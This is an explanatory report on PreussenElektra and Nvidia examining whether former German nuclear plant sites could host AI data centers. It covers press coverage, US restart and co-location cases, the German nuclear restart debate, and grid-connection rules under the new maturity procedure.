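# Nvidia and the Reuse of Shut-Down German Nuclear Sites for AI Data Centers

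## What PreussenElektra and Nvidia announced

PreussenElektra is dismantling eight shut-down nuclear power plants in Germany. On 21 October 2026 it announced that it would examine with the US chip designer Nvidia whether the sites of these plants suit large data centers for artificial intelligence, which Nvidia calls "AI factories". The data centers would reuse the industrial land, the strong connection to the high-voltage grid and perhaps the cooling system. The reactors would stay shut. The companies have not yet chosen a site or committed any money.

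PreussenElektra contributes its knowledge of the land, infrastructure and general conditions at its plants, according to World Nuclear News' *NVIDIA to consider data centres at former German nuclear sites* (2026), the fullest account of the company's statement. Nvidia, as technology partner, will set out what an AI factory requires and look at possible technical concepts for the sites. The companies want to compare these requirements with what the sites offer to learn which locations they could develop further, and under what conditions.

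PreussenElektra stressed that the review is open-ended and described it as a first step in assessing the technical, infrastructural, economic and regulatory prerequisites. "It does not currently entail any concrete investment or location decisions," the company added. Permits are even further off, since the partners have yet to examine the regulatory conditions. *不重启反应堆！英伟达要把核电站改成AI数据中心* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet Kuaikeji carried by Sina, noted that there is also no approved development plan or final building agreement.

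World Nuclear News quotes an executive from each company. Guido Knott, who chairs PreussenElektra's management board, wants to examine "whether and how" AI factories can use the sites, and hopes for new economic impetus in the surrounding regions. Markus Hacker, a senior regional director at Nvidia, was slightly more positive about former industrial sites in general, which he said offer "ideal conditions". He promised only to examine how far PreussenElektra's own sites meet the requirements.

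### The companies and the eight plants

PreussenElektra belongs to E.ON, a German energy group that now mainly runs regional electricity and gas networks and sells energy. The subsidiary used to operate nuclear plants and now dismantles them. Its stated strategy is to find new, profitable uses for the land. Reusing plants and sites for new purposes is one of the main aims of decommissioning, according to a definition quoted in a brochure on the subject by GRS (2026), Germany's expert organization for nuclear safety.

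The plants closed over almost three decades. Würgassen and Stade stopped before Germany decided to end nuclear power in 2011, after the reactor accidents at Fukushima in Japan. According to *Stilllegung und Rückbau von Kernkraftwerken* (2022), by the nuclear industry association KernD, eight German plants lost their right to generate power in 2011, and the remaining nine received fixed production quotas and closing dates. Unterweser and Isar 1 were among the eight. The last German reactors, including Isar 2, stopped on 15 April 2023.

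| Plant | Federal state | River | Last year of generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Würgassen | North Rhine-Westphalia | Weser | 1994 |
| Stade | Lower Saxony | Elbe | 2003 |
| Unterweser | Lower Saxony | Weser | 2011 |
| Isar 1 | Bavaria | Isar | 2011 |
| Grafenrheinfeld | Bavaria | Main | 2015 |
| Grohnde | Lower Saxony | Weser | 2021 |
| Brokdorf | Schleswig-Holstein | Elbe | 2021 |
| Isar 2 | Bavaria | Isar | 2023 |

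Isar 1 and Isar 2 stand side by side near Landshut, so the eight plants occupy seven sites, but several reports refer to eight, including a photo caption in World Nuclear News. PreussenElektra has not said whether the review covers all seven, so there are at most seven candidates.

### What an AI factory is, and why Germany wants more of them

A data center is a building full of computers, together with the equipment that powers, connects and cools them. In an AI data center, most of the computing is done by graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Developers use them to train a model, which means using large amounts of data to adjust its billions of internal numbers, and then to run the model for its users. Nvidia designs the GPUs that most AI developers buy. It also sells complete computer systems and publishes designs for entire data centers,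 but other companies usually build and operate the buildings. The word "factory" is a marketing term that likens the data center to a plant turning electricity and data into tokens, the fragments of text or other output that a model produces.

Megawatts (MW) measure power, the rate at which a facility draws electricity, which determines how large a grid connection it needs. Terawatt-hours (TWh) measure energy, the amount of electricity it uses over a period, usually a year. One terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours. A data center drawing a constant 100 MW would use 876,000 megawatt-hours in a year (100 MW × 8,760 hours), or just under 0.9 TWh.

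In its data center strategy of March 2026, the German government put the country's installed data center capacity at 2,980 MW, about 500 MW of it for AI. By 2030 it wants to double the total to roughly 6,000 MW and quadruple the AI capacity to roughly 2,000 MW. AI would account for about half of the growth, or 1,500 MW, which is equivalent to five data centers of 300 MW each.

The nuclear reactor at Grohnde had a gross output of about 1,430 MW, nearly three times the capacity of all the AI data centers in Germany. This helps explain the interest in the power lines that still run to such sites. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because a site's feed-in capacity (the power it may send into the grid) is separate from its withdrawal capacity (the power it may take out).

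Electricity use is also forecast to grow, though less steeply. German data centers consumed 20 TWh in 2024, about 4 percent of the country's electricity, and are forecast to consume about 31 TWh in 2030. Both consumption figures appear in the *Stellungnahme zur Anhörung der Enquetekommission IV* (2026), which the Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's computer science society, submitted to a commission of the North Rhine-Westphalia state parliament. If capacity doubled, as the government intends, and operators used it as heavily as they do now, consumption would reach about 40 TWh, well above the forecast. The society warned against treating the problem mainly as a shortage of computing power and considered efficient use of the infrastructure just as important as its size.

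Politicians and companies usually justify the expansion with "sovereignty", meaning that German firms and authorities should be able to run AI on machines inside the country, under German and European law. Deutsche Telekom used the word for the AI factory it set up with Nvidia in Munich. In the company's announcement, *AI sovereignty for Germany and Europe*, Schindera gave the factory's size as up to 10,000 GPUs and said they would raise Germany's AI computing power by around 50 percent. That percentage cannot be based on the same count as the government's 500 MW, because 10,000 such chips, with their servers and cooling, need something like 20 MW.

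### The headlines

Most of the press made stronger claims than PreussenElektra had. World Nuclear News used the cautious verb "consider". On 30 October, the Polish technology site Spider's Web published *Zamienią elektrownie jądrowe w centra danych. Cel jest inny, niż myślisz* (2026), whose headline begins, in translation, "They will turn nuclear power plants into data centers". The more careful summary beneath it states that Nvidia wants to check whether the old plants could serve AI.

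Some coverage also attributed the idea to Nvidia, although PreussenElektra made the announcement, about its own land and in line with its own strategy. ServerNews' *Nvidia предложила превратить выведенные из эксплуатации немецкие АЭС в ЦОД* (2026), a Russian trade report based on a Bloomberg article of 22 October, credits Nvidia in its headline with proposing the conversion. The body of the report says that an energy company is assessing the idea with Nvidia's support, and adds that it may never be put into practice. Kuaikeji likewise reported that Nvidia "wants to" convert the plants. The emphasis on Nvidia is probably due to its far greater fame, but it could lead readers to think that the chip company had picked out German nuclear sites and was about to build on them.

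The British technology site TechRadar published *Nvidia and PreussenElektra to evaluate shuttered nuclear sites* (Udinmwen, 2026). According to its page title, Nvidia aims "to save billions" on "8 former atomic sites", though no binding deals exist. Without a site, a size or a budget, nobody can calculate a saving of billions.

### Where the claim of savings comes from

In the statement as World Nuclear News reports it, PreussenElektra said that power plant sites generally offer good prerequisites, citing their land, grid connections and established infrastructure. Neither company promised lower costs or a shorter building time in that account. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese outlet ITHome, Nvidia sees the reuse of industrial land as a promising approach for Germany, and the review is meant to show whether existing sites can make a meaningful contribution under defined technical,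 economic and energy conditions.

News outlets seem to have turned "good prerequisites" into a claim that building on the sites would be cheaper. Three reports made this claim on 26 October, and none attributed it to either company. ITHome wrote, in the text republished as Sina's *德国普鲁士电力与英伟达合作，评估停运核电站改建AI工厂可行性* (2026), that building on old nuclear sites can lower the upfront investment. ServerNews expected savings on the supporting engineering infrastructure, but it is unclear whether that sentence came from Bloomberg or the Russian journalist. DoNews' *德企拟在退役核电站旧址建AI数据中心* (2026), a news flash labelled as written by an AI model, used the strongest wording, saying that the sites can "markedly" reduce the cost of AI infrastructure. It also listed mature cooling systems as an advantage, while ITHome had written only that the cooling systems might be reusable.

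The claim about saving time also comes from Kuaikeji. The outlet argued that starting from nothing is slow because it requires finding a site, getting approval for an industrial area, securing cooling water and connecting to the high-voltage grid, while retired nuclear plants, in its words, happen to come with all of this. The argument is reasonable, but it is the outlet's own, and it treats as settled the points that PreussenElektra and Nvidia say they will examine.

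EconoTimes' *PreussenElektra and Nvidia Review Former Nuclear Sites for AI Data Centers* (2026) also reports a claim by Nvidia about installation speed that is separate from the German project. Nvidia projects that its Vera Rubin computer systems could begin work within as little as 14 days at a prepared data center, against about six months for a conventional installation. The projection covers only the time after the land, building, power and cooling are in place, so it has no bearing on whether a former nuclear site gets a developer to that point sooner.

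In March 2026 NVIDIA (2026) also announced work with Emerald AI and six energy companies, among them AES, Constellation and Vistra, on AI factories that would "connect to the grid faster". These data centers are supposed to connect faster because they can adjust their demand or draw on their own energy resources to support the grid. An operator could try this on a former nuclear site or on undeveloped land.

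The general argument for reusing old power plant sites predates the announcement and has serious advocates. In *Data Center zwischen Industrieumbau und Energieengpass*, the consultancy PwC argues that where grid expansion in Germany lags behind demand, developers can use closed plants and industrial areas to shorten the "time to power" (the time from the start of a project until it can draw the electricity it needs). The claim of savings therefore deserves a proper test. But it is a hypothesis about a type of site, and nobody has yet published a calculation for any of PreussenElektra's seven locations.

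### Who would build, own or rent

A data center needs someone to pay for it, an owner and operator, and usually one or more large customers who commit to renting capacity before construction starts. Nvidia is called a technology partner, but it has not said that it would take on any of these roles. It would still have an interest in the project, since an AI factory built to its specifications would presumably use its chips.

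In E.ON's results call on 11 November, three weeks after the announcement, chief financial officer Nadia Jakobi called the work "a very first step", according to EconoTimes' *PreussenElektra and NVIDIA Assess Former German Nuclear Sites for AI Data Centers* (2026). She said that each location would need its own assessment and that she hoped the sites would become available soon, but she gave no date. According to the same article, the companies had disclosed no shortlist, tenant, investment sum, construction schedule, power supply arrangement or grid capacity for any individual site. They had also not said when they would next report on the review.

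The Munich project had firmer commitments. Deutsche Telekom publicly backed the facility, SAP was to supply the technology platform, and Schindera said the partnership was worth one billion euros.

Other German energy companies have separate plans. EnBW wants to build a data center at its former nuclear plant in Neckarwestheim, and Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Streit in Neckarwestheim* (2026) reports a local dispute over the project. Uniper hopes to attract data centers to more than ten of its power plant sites and describes three projects as well advanced, according to *Uniper will Rechenzentren an Kraftwerksstandorten ansiedeln*. Progress at those sites is evidence that developers take the idea seriously, but it does not make Brokdorf or Grohnde more likely to have a tenant.

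### The argument in five premises

Neither PreussenElektra nor Nvidia has set out the case for site reuse (putting a new facility on the land of a closed plant and using its infrastructure, without running the reactor) as a complete argument. Put together from their remarks and from the press coverage, it needs five premises:

1. **The grid connection can serve a large consumer.** Engineers designed it mainly to carry electricity away from a power plant. A data center needs the flow in the other direction, day and night, and it needs the right to withdraw that much power.
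2. **The land is free in time.** Dismantling is still under way at most of the plants, and a developer needs a usable plot by a date on which lenders and customers can rely.
3. **Electricity and cooling are available.** A former nuclear plant generates nothing, so an AI factory there would have to buy its power like any other consumer. The old cooling system helps only if it still exists and suits a building full of chips.
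4. **No stronger claim on the site stands in the way.** Radioactive waste remains in storage at former plants, other energy projects may want the same land or the same connection, and local authorities have a say in what follows.
5. **The result is cheaper and faster than a greenfield site**, meaning land that nobody has built on before and that has no industrial connections. This is a comparison, so a list of the old site's advantages cannot establish it without the costs and delays on both sides.

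All five premises have to hold at the same site. A strong grid connection at one plant doesn't help a data center built on cleared land at another, so Jakobi's remark about individual assessments matters more than the number of sites in the headlines. The fifth premise also depends on the other four, because a connection that needs rebuilding or a plot that becomes available several years late would use up the savings that are supposed to justify choosing the site.

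## Reusing a site, restarting a reactor, or building beside a working one

Plans for AI data centers involve nuclear plants in three ways. In site reuse, which PreussenElektra and Nvidia are examining, the reactor stays shut and the data center buys its electricity from the grid. In a restart, the owner brings a shut-down reactor back into operation and sells the output to a technology company, whose data centers may be elsewhere. In co-location, a new data center draws its power from a running reactor beside it.

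| | Site reuse | Restart | Co-location |
|---|---|---|---|
| New generation | None | The reactor's entire output | None |
| Effect on the grid | The data center's full demand comes on top of existing demand | The reactor's output offsets the new demand | The data center uses electricity that other customers used before |
| Main permits | Planning and building permits; release of former nuclear land from nuclear supervision | Approval to operate the reactor; in Germany, parliament must first change the law | Planning and building permits; approval of the supply arrangement |

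A data center drawing a constant 300 MW on the site of a closed reactor would leave 300 MW less for the grid's other customers. If a 615 MW reactor restarted to supply it, those customers would gain 315 MW. If the data center were built beside a reactor that was already running, they would again have 300 MW less, because the plant's existing customers would have to get that power elsewhere. Building beside a running reactor can save on power lines but adds no electricity, and it is impossible in Germany today because every power reactor there is shut down.

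Press coverage blurred these differences. A headline for Udinmwen's TechRadar report implied that Nvidia had ruled out turning the plants "back on", but that isn't Nvidia's decision. The company's other projects add to the confusion. According to World Nuclear News' *AtkinsRéalis collaborates with Nvidia on nuclear-powered AI factories*, Nvidia is also working with AtkinsRéalis, the Canadian engineering group that holds the exclusive license for CANDU reactors, on how those reactors could meet the needs of large AI data centers.

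### Restart: Duane Arnold and Google

Duane Arnold, a 615 MW plant in Iowa, closed in 2020. Its main customer had agreed to pay $110 million to leave its supply contract early, and a windstorm then wrecked the cooling towers. The owner, NextEra Energy, planned to put a solar farm and batteries on the site, according to Covering Companies, a journalism site of the City University of New York. In October 2025 NextEra announced that it would instead restart the reactor by early 2029 and sell electricity to Google under a 25-year contract.

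The project has since advanced, but it still lacks its most important approval. In June 2026 the Iowa Utilities Commission issued a certificate for the plant's construction and operation. In September the US Department of Energy closed a loan of up to $1.9 billion for the restart, World Nuclear News reported in *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart* (2026). But regulators still have to approve the restart itself, as Stan noted in *US lends $1.9bn to restart Duane Arnold for Google* (2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety authority, has no formal policy for reviving a plant in decommissioning, so owners apply for exemptions from that status. Wallace Taylor, a local lawyer and Sierra Club official, told Covering Companies that this route bypasses a formal rulemaking with public input.

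NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, defends the project by saying that it adds power generation to meet new demand, which should spare existing customers the cost of growth. PreussenElektra could not use this argument for an AI factory at Brokdorf.

Duane Arnold is the third planned US restart, after Palisades in Michigan and the Crane plant in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island. Microsoft has signed a 20-year contract for Crane's electricity, according to heise's *Microsoft's AI*. Public money plays a large part in US restarts. The Department of Energy has financed three restarts, as Walton reported in *NextEra secures $1.9B DOE loan for Duane Arnold nuclear restart* (2026).

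### Co-location: Susquehanna and Amazon

The best-known case of co-location is at Susquehanna, a nuclear plant of about 2,500 MW in Pennsylvania. In 2024 Amazon bought a data center campus beside it from Talen Energy, the plant's majority owner, for $650 million. The campus was to take electricity directly from the plant rather than through the public grid. The utility groups Exelon and American Electric Power objected that the campus would still depend on the grid while avoiding up to $140 million a year in transmission costs, which other customers would have to pay.

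In November 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission, rejected an agreement that would have let the two working reactors supply 480 MW directly to the data center next door, up from 300 MW. In June 2025 Talen and Amazon announced a revised contract for up to 1,920 MW, running to 2042, under which the electricity would pass through the grid and Amazon would pay for transmission. Talen expected to switch the data center to grid supply in spring 2026.

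The closest US parallel to the German idea is a former uranium enrichment site in Paducah, Kentucky, which never had a power reactor. In July 2026 the Department of Energy, NextEra and other companies agreed to turn it into a $100 billion data center hub. Natural gas and battery storage are to power it (Tamborrino 2026, *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*). w.media's *US DOE partners with Brookfield, NextEra* reports a size of 1.8 GW and expected completion in 2031, and says the state regulator has not yet approved the power contract. PreussenElektra and Nvidia have not named a power source, whereas the Kentucky developers did so when they announced their project.

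### The German restart debate

Restarting a reactor seems an obvious way to supply an AI factory on a German nuclear site with electricity that the country does not yet generate. KernD, the German nuclear association, whose members include the reactor builders Framatome and Westinghouse, called for restarts in 2025. It argued that up to six reactors could return within three to five years, and that each would cost 1 to 3 billion euros, depending on how far dismantling had gone. According to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear association calls for restart of reactors*, the association blamed current policy for uncompetitive electricity prices, dependence on imports and higher emissions from coal plants that have to run for longer. It presented reactors as a complement to wind and solar power, whose output varies.

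Duane Arnold's restart provides a rough check on KernD's cost estimate, which is 700 to 2,100 euros per kilowatt for a reactor of Grohnde's size (about 1,430 MW). The US loan for Duane Arnold alone is about $3,100 per kilowatt, or some 2,800 euros at the exchange rate World Nuclear News used, about 1.1 dollars per euro. NextEra may not draw the whole loan, and large reactors tend to cost less per kilowatt than small ones. But Duane Arnold's reactor is still in place, so KernD's lower figure is hard to believe for German plants that are already being dismantled.

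In June 2026 a group of former plant managers and nuclear experts, including Hans-Joachim Mueller from PreussenElektra's Brokdorf plant, made a similar appeal in a letter to Chancellor Friedrich Merz. The signatories relied on a study by the consultancy Radiant Energy Group and the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia, which concluded that up to 14 reactors could be modernized, more than twice KernD's number. The study's candidates include even extensively dismantled plants. According to the study, the electricity would be cheap enough to attract investors without state support, provided that politicians remove the obstacles.

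According to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, the managers want the government to suspend dismantling at potential sites, amend the Atomic Energy Act and simplify procedures for new nuclear permits and environmental assessments. They also concede that plant operators "have no interest in resuming reactor operation" under the current framework. In the commentary *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, Felix Schneider (2026) criticized the study for concentrating on the technical condition of the plants and largely ignoring the legal, social and economic setting.

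The owners had explained their refusal in earnings calls in November 2024, before KernD made its appeal. E.ON's Nadia Jakobi saw no economically sensible way to bring the plants back, even if it were technically possible. Markus Krebber, who heads the energy company RWE, said the plants had lost their permits and that RWE would need help to train staff and a long-term contract to sell the electricity, to protect it against another political reversal. S&P Global's *German utilities say no way back for nuclear power despite market hype* (2024) quotes his estimate that the work would take "probably three, four years", so the reactors would start up under the next government.

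Krebber's estimate is close to KernD's three to five years. The two sides differ more over who should bear the risk that a later government closes the reactors again. Technology companies could offer long-term contracts, as Google and Microsoft have done in the United States. But a private customer cannot stop a parliament from changing the law, so RWE would probably want a state guarantee as well.

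Chancellor Merz ruled out a return to nuclear power in March 2026. DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026) reported him as saying that earlier governments had decided on the phase-out and it could no longer be reversed. "I regret this," he said. His Christian Democrats favor nuclear power, but their coalition partner, the Social Democrats, oppose it. A majority without them would need the votes of the far-right AfD, with which Merz refuses to work. The AfD proposed a restart that month, according to CNA's *歐洲能源變局／另類選擇黨欲重啟核電 德國反核世代：不能再走回頭路* (2026). Carsten Schneider, the Social Democratic environment minister, said nuclear energy had already cost taxpayers billions and still depended on state support. But he was responding to a European proposal for new reactors, so his argument applies less directly to existing plants.

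In November the expert council of R21, a conservative think tank, called for nuclear energy to play a larger part in the power system, according to Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026). At an R21 conference, Patrick Graichen, a former state secretary in the economics ministry, acknowledged that keeping the last reactors running in 2023 would have provided more electricity at relatively low running costs, but he denied that closing them had been a mistake. Jendrischik's *Graichen, Atomkraft und Bojanowskis Mogelpackung* (2026) reports that Graichen considers the risk of a catastrophic accident too high, and that the war in Ukraine has strengthened this view. He also called new reactors far too expensive. Of these two objections, only the risk of an accident applies equally to restarting a reactor.

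Robert Habeck, the economics minister at the time of the final shutdown, made the same concession in early December, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Habeck räumt ein* (2026). Faktenfackel's *NIUS* (2026) reports that he put the effect on electricity prices at a low single-digit percentage. Guido Knott of PreussenElektra went further and called the 2023 shutdown a "Riesenfehler" (huge mistake), according to *Eon-Atomchef kritisiert Habecks Atom-Eingeständnis* (2026).

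None of this is a case for a restart now. In 2023 the owners had working reactors and trained crews, and could have kept generating power without rebuilding anything. Three years later, an owner would have to spend billions before selling any electricity. So a person can regret the shutdown, as Merz and Knott do, and still think it is too late to reverse.

### Would a data center rule out a later restart?

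It is too late at most of PreussenElektra's sites to object, as supporters of nuclear power might, that an AI factory would occupy a site Germany could one day need for a reactor. Würgassen and Stade closed more than twenty years ago. KernD's figure of six matches the number of reactors that closed in 2021 and 2023, three of which (Grohnde, Brokdorf and Isar 2) belong to PreussenElektra. The Radiant study's figure of 14 must include reactors that stopped in 2011.

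No law or technical standard defines when dismantling has gone too far for a restart, but cutting up the reactor pressure vessel is a reasonable marker. Operators have replaced steam generators at many plants, but the vessel, a thick steel container around the reactor core, is so hard to replace that its condition usually limits a plant's life. Once workers have cut it up, restarting the plant would mean installing a new reactor in an old building.

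Isar 2 is approaching that point. In October 2026 the company received the final dismantling permit, which covers the vessel and the shield around it. idowa's *Der Rückbau von Isar 1 und 2 in Essenbach und die Frage* (2026) reported that workers were already cutting up the vessel's internal parts and preparing to remove the steam generators. Renewable Energy Industry reported that Grohnde has its second dismantling permit too. Isar 2 and Grohnde may still be recoverable on KernD's terms, but each month of work makes a restart more expensive.

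PreussenElektra is dismantling these plants whether or not Nvidia finds the sites suitable. A data center on spare land would leave the reactor building untouched, and the two can operate side by side, as they do at Susquehanna. They would not compete for the same grid rights, because a reactor needs feed-in capacity and a data center needs withdrawal capacity. The objection that a data center would prevent a restart would be stronger if the developer used the reactor's own plot or took over its cooling system, or if PreussenElektra dismantled a plant faster to meet a tenant's deadline.

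For a developer, the opposite risk, a halt to dismantling, may be greater. The former managers want the government to suspend the work, and the Radiant study assumes that it will stop in January 2027. That is very unlikely because Merz is opposed. But if a later government ordered a halt, land still occupied by reactor buildings would remain unavailable, and an AI factory planned for it would have to wait.

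## Whether the old grid connection can supply a data center

The grid connection is probably the most valuable thing a closed power plant could offer a data center developer. The German government's *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2026) lists scarce connection capacity and long waits among the country's weaknesses, and makes securing and speeding up connections its first energy goal. PreussenElektra counts the connection among the advantages of power plant sites, but E.ON's Nadia Jakobi said in November only that former plants may offer large connections, according to EconoTimes.

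The plants had powerful grid connections. Grohnde could send about 1,360 MW into the grid, several times what a 300 MW data center would need. But to draw power from the grid, a data center needs suitable equipment, a contract that allows it, and enough spare capacity on the lines leading to the site; of these, the old plant provides only part of the equipment.

### What remains when a plant closes

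The generator of a large nuclear plant produces electricity at 20,000 to 30,000 volts. Step-up transformers raise this to 380,000 volts, the highest level in the German grid, and a short line carries the power to a substation where several long-distance lines meet. Each line and each large customer connects to the substation through a bay (Schaltfeld), a set of switches and circuit breakers that can disconnect it from the rest of the substation. The plant also has a smaller reserve connection, which supplies its pumps and controls when the generator is not running.

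E.ON owned both the plants and the transmission grid around them until it sold the grid to TenneT in 2010. All seven PreussenElektra sites lie in TenneT's area, so TenneT owns the lines and substations. PreussenElektra generally owns the step-up transformers and the switchgear on the plant's land. The exact boundary depends on each site's connection contract, and those contracts are not public.

TenneT's equipment stays in service after a plant closes because it also supplies the region and carries electricity across the country. Two long-distance lines under construction, SuedLink and SuedOstLink, will bring wind power to substations near the Grafenrheinfeld and Isar sites.

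PreussenElektra's own equipment is less useful to a data center. Its transformers can carry power in either direction, but engineers designed them for a single generator, and owners usually remove such transformers during dismantling. A developer would probably have to buy new ones. Michael Stangel, a regional manager at the distribution grid operator Westnetz, said that a new transformer installation used to take three to six months and now takes three to five years, according to Jendrischik (2026), in *Rheinisches Revier*.

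The developer would also have to build its own substation. According to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) zum „Reifegradverfahren“ für Netzanschlussanträge von Speicheranlagen und Großverbrauchern* (2026), by Germany's four transmission system operators (Vier ÜNB), the operator provides a connection point at its substation, and the customer builds the line to it and everything beyond. At a former plant this line would be short, so the developer would avoid much of the work of securing a route across other people's land.

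The substation bay may be the most valuable part of the old grid connection. In a position paper, the four transmission system operators expect demand for grid connections to exceed supply for some time, above all for bays (Übertragungsnetzbetreiber 2026). They know of bays rated at more than a gigawatt that a single customer uses for only 150 to 300 MW. Adding bays means enlarging substations, and the operators say they compete for the necessary land with other projects such as battery storage. A large bay that a nuclear plant no longer needs would therefore give the site an advantage over most greenfield sites, provided that PreussenElektra is allowed to keep it for a data center.

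### Who holds the right to the connection

No general rule in German energy law converts a closed plant's right to supply electricity to the grid into a right to draw electricity from it. PreussenElektra may still hold connection contracts for some of its sites, since dismantling them requires electricity.

The withdrawal capacity in those contracts is probably small. Grohnde used about 70 MW of its generator's output itself. When the reactor was offline, the plant had to draw power from the grid, but it had no reason to reserve hundreds of megawatts for this. A 300 MW data center would need several times what the plant used.

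According to Vier ÜNB, a customer can change the contracted capacity of an existing connection outside the normal award procedure only if it keeps using the grid in broadly the same way, no construction is necessary and the grid can handle the change. The four operators give a switch from feeding in electricity to mainly consuming it as an example that fails this test, and PreussenElektra would be asking for that switch. An AI factory at a former nuclear plant would therefore have to apply through the maturity procedure (Reifegradverfahren), which the operators have used to award connections since April 2026. It would compete there with everyone else who wants capacity from the same part of the grid.

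PreussenElektra also could not freely pass its connection on to a data center company. In their position paper, the transmission system operators ask for a rule that any transfer of capacity needs the grid operator's consent, to prevent speculation. Capacity reserved through the maturity procedure is tied to one project and one technology, so PreussenElektra could not reserve it for a battery now and give it to a data center later.

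The Bundesregierung's August 2026 bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Energiewirtschaftsrechts* (2026), could further weaken the position of owners of idle connections. It would let a grid operator reduce a customer's reserved capacity if the customer has not fully used it for more than five years and will probably never need it. The new limit would be the highest power measured in those five years, and the operator would have to give twelve months' notice. Brokdorf and Grohnde shut down at the end of 2021, so they reach the five-year mark at the end of 2026. All the other plants except Isar 2 passed it long ago.

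The bill also requires operators to consider planned expansion and investments that the customer has made or firmly ordered. A signed data center project might therefore protect a connection, but an open-ended review would do little to protect it. *Netzpaket im Bundestag* (2026) reports that the Bundestag's economic committee took up the bill on 7 October, when the industry associations BSW-Solar and BNE called for fundamental changes.

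### Why a consumer is harder to connect than a power station

Even with a substation bay and a contract, a data center can draw only as much power as the surrounding lines can deliver. Grid operators plan by the n-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one element, such as a line or a transformer, without overloading the rest. A substation that can absorb the output of a large power station can often supply only a much smaller consumer.

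A hypothetical substation has two circuits to the rest of the grid, each able to carry 1,000 MW, and local demand of 700 MW. Under the n-1 rule, the operator must assume that one circuit has failed, leaving 1,000 MW of capacity.

| | 1,400 MW power station | New data center |
|---|---|---|
| Local demand | 700 MW | 700 MW |
| Flow on the circuits | 1,400 − 700 = 700 MW outward | 700 MW inward, plus the data center |
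| Capacity with one circuit lost | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Result | Fits, with 300 MW to spare | At most 300 MW |

The circuits can carry the power station's output because the region uses half of it before it reaches them. A data center would instead add to the region's demand. Once the station closes, the circuits have to bring in the 700 MW that it used to supply locally, which takes up most of the capacity a data center could otherwise use.

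Local demand also changes through the day and the year. A power station strains the grid connection most when local demand is lowest, and a data center does so when it is highest. If demand in the example fell to 400 MW on a summer night, the station would send out 1,000 MW, the most the connection could carry. If the region needed 900 MW on a winter evening, only 100 MW would be left for a data center.

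Real substations have more than two circuits and belong to a dense network, so only the grid operator's calculations can give the figure for Grohnde or Isar. The calculations must also account for voltage, which large generators help keep steady. The example still shows why a plant's old output is a poor guide to how large a data center its site can supply.

A site beside a power plant does not always get an easy grid connection. Rommerskirchen, in the Rhineland's coal region, is developing a business park for data centers, industry and logistics next to the Neurath coal plant. Mayor Martin Mertens has had to put off several investors, including a data center operator, because the park can get no more than one megawatt for construction work until the early 2030s. According to Jendrischik, the region produces enough electricity but lacks capacity in the distribution grid, the lower-voltage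 network that supplies towns and most businesses.

PreussenElektra's sites have an advantage over Rommerskirchen because the developer of a large data center beside a 380,000-volt substation could apply directly to TenneT and avoid the bottleneck in the distribution grid. But the data center would still need a substation bay and spare capacity in the transmission grid.

### From first come to most mature

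Until 2026, the transmission system operators had to handle applications to connect large consumers and batteries in the order they arrived, even if a project was unlikely to go ahead or its location made little sense for the grid. This encouraged developers to apply early and submit many applications, especially for large batteries, which store electricity when it is cheap so it can be sold when it is expensive.

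Germany's four transmission system operators told the economy ministry that by September 2025 they had applications to connect about 250 GW of batteries (Vier ÜNB, *Workshop BMWE mit 4-ÜNB-Taskforce Netzanschluss*, 2025). That is about three times the country's peak electricity demand. Many of the applications were speculative, so under the first-come, first-served rule, serious projects, including data centers, could wait behind batteries that would never be built. The operators called the rule untenable.

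One obstacle to a new method was the KraftNAV, an ordinance that governs grid connections for power stations of 100 MW or more. The operators had been applying its rigid rules to large batteries, but in late 2025 the government clarified that the ordinance does not cover them. According to a presentation by Jahns (2026) of the transmission system operator 50Hertz, this allowed the operators to introduce a new procedure for consumers and storage with legal certainty. Power stations and renewable plants still have separate rules.

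The maturity procedure works in rounds. Applicants submit their documents by a deadline, and the operators study the projects together. Every project has to meet minimum requirements. If several want the same scarce capacity, the operators score them in four categories:

| Category | Weight | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | 30% | A firm right to the land; a permit strategy that the authorities have seen |
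| Technical concept | 30% | Plans for the project, its substation and the connecting line |
| The applicant | 30% | The company's substance, orders for critical equipment, creditworthiness |
| Benefit to the grid | 10% | Sharing a connection between different technologies |

In their original February concept, the operators gave each of the four categories a weight of 25 percent, according to a table by the law firm Gleiss Lutz. They later shifted weight from shared connections to the other three.

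PreussenElektra could score well on land rights, since owning or leasing the site earns the most points. A developer on a greenfield site may have only an option to buy. But the grid operators judge a project by its least secure plot and want evidence that the land is available, so land under a half-dismantled reactor building might not qualify.

The site's short line to the substation would save money and construction time but do little to win the connection. The operators ignore the distance to the substation when they assess the land, according to Vier ÜNB. A project that needs no separate route for its line meets the minimum requirement for that part of the application but gets no points for it, unless the applicant submits route documents anyway.

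The review with Nvidia would score poorly in the other categories at this stage. A strong application needs a technical design, talks with the permit authorities and reserved production slots for transformers and other equipment with long delivery times. The applicant also needs good credit of its own. The operators do not accept a parent company's credit rating, so a new project company at Brokdorf could not use E.ON's.

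To accept an offer, an applicant must pay a deposit of 1,500 euros per megawatt, or 450,000 euros for 300 MW. The operator keeps the deposit if the project fails because of risks the applicant bears, which include permits and political conditions. The deposit is too small to discourage speculative bids for a project worth billions, so the scoring has to screen out most of them.

### The first round

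On 1 December 2026 the operators announced that in the first round they had offered 54 of 346 projects connections with a combined capacity of 23 GW (Clean Energy Wire, *Germany's grid operators grant 23 GW in new connections*, 2026). *54 neue Netzanschlüsse im ersten Reifegradverfahren der Übertragungsnetzbetreiber vergeben* (2026) reports that 35 of the 54 projects are large batteries and 12 are data centers. The other seven include industrial plants and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen.

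| Use | Projects in the first round | Capacity offered | Capacity granted before the new procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 35 | 12.4 GW | 66.4 GW |
| Data centers | 12 | 5.6 GW | 4.5 GW |
| Electrolysers and other industry | 7 | about 5 GW | 6.2 GW |
| Total | 54 | 23 GW | 77.1 GW |

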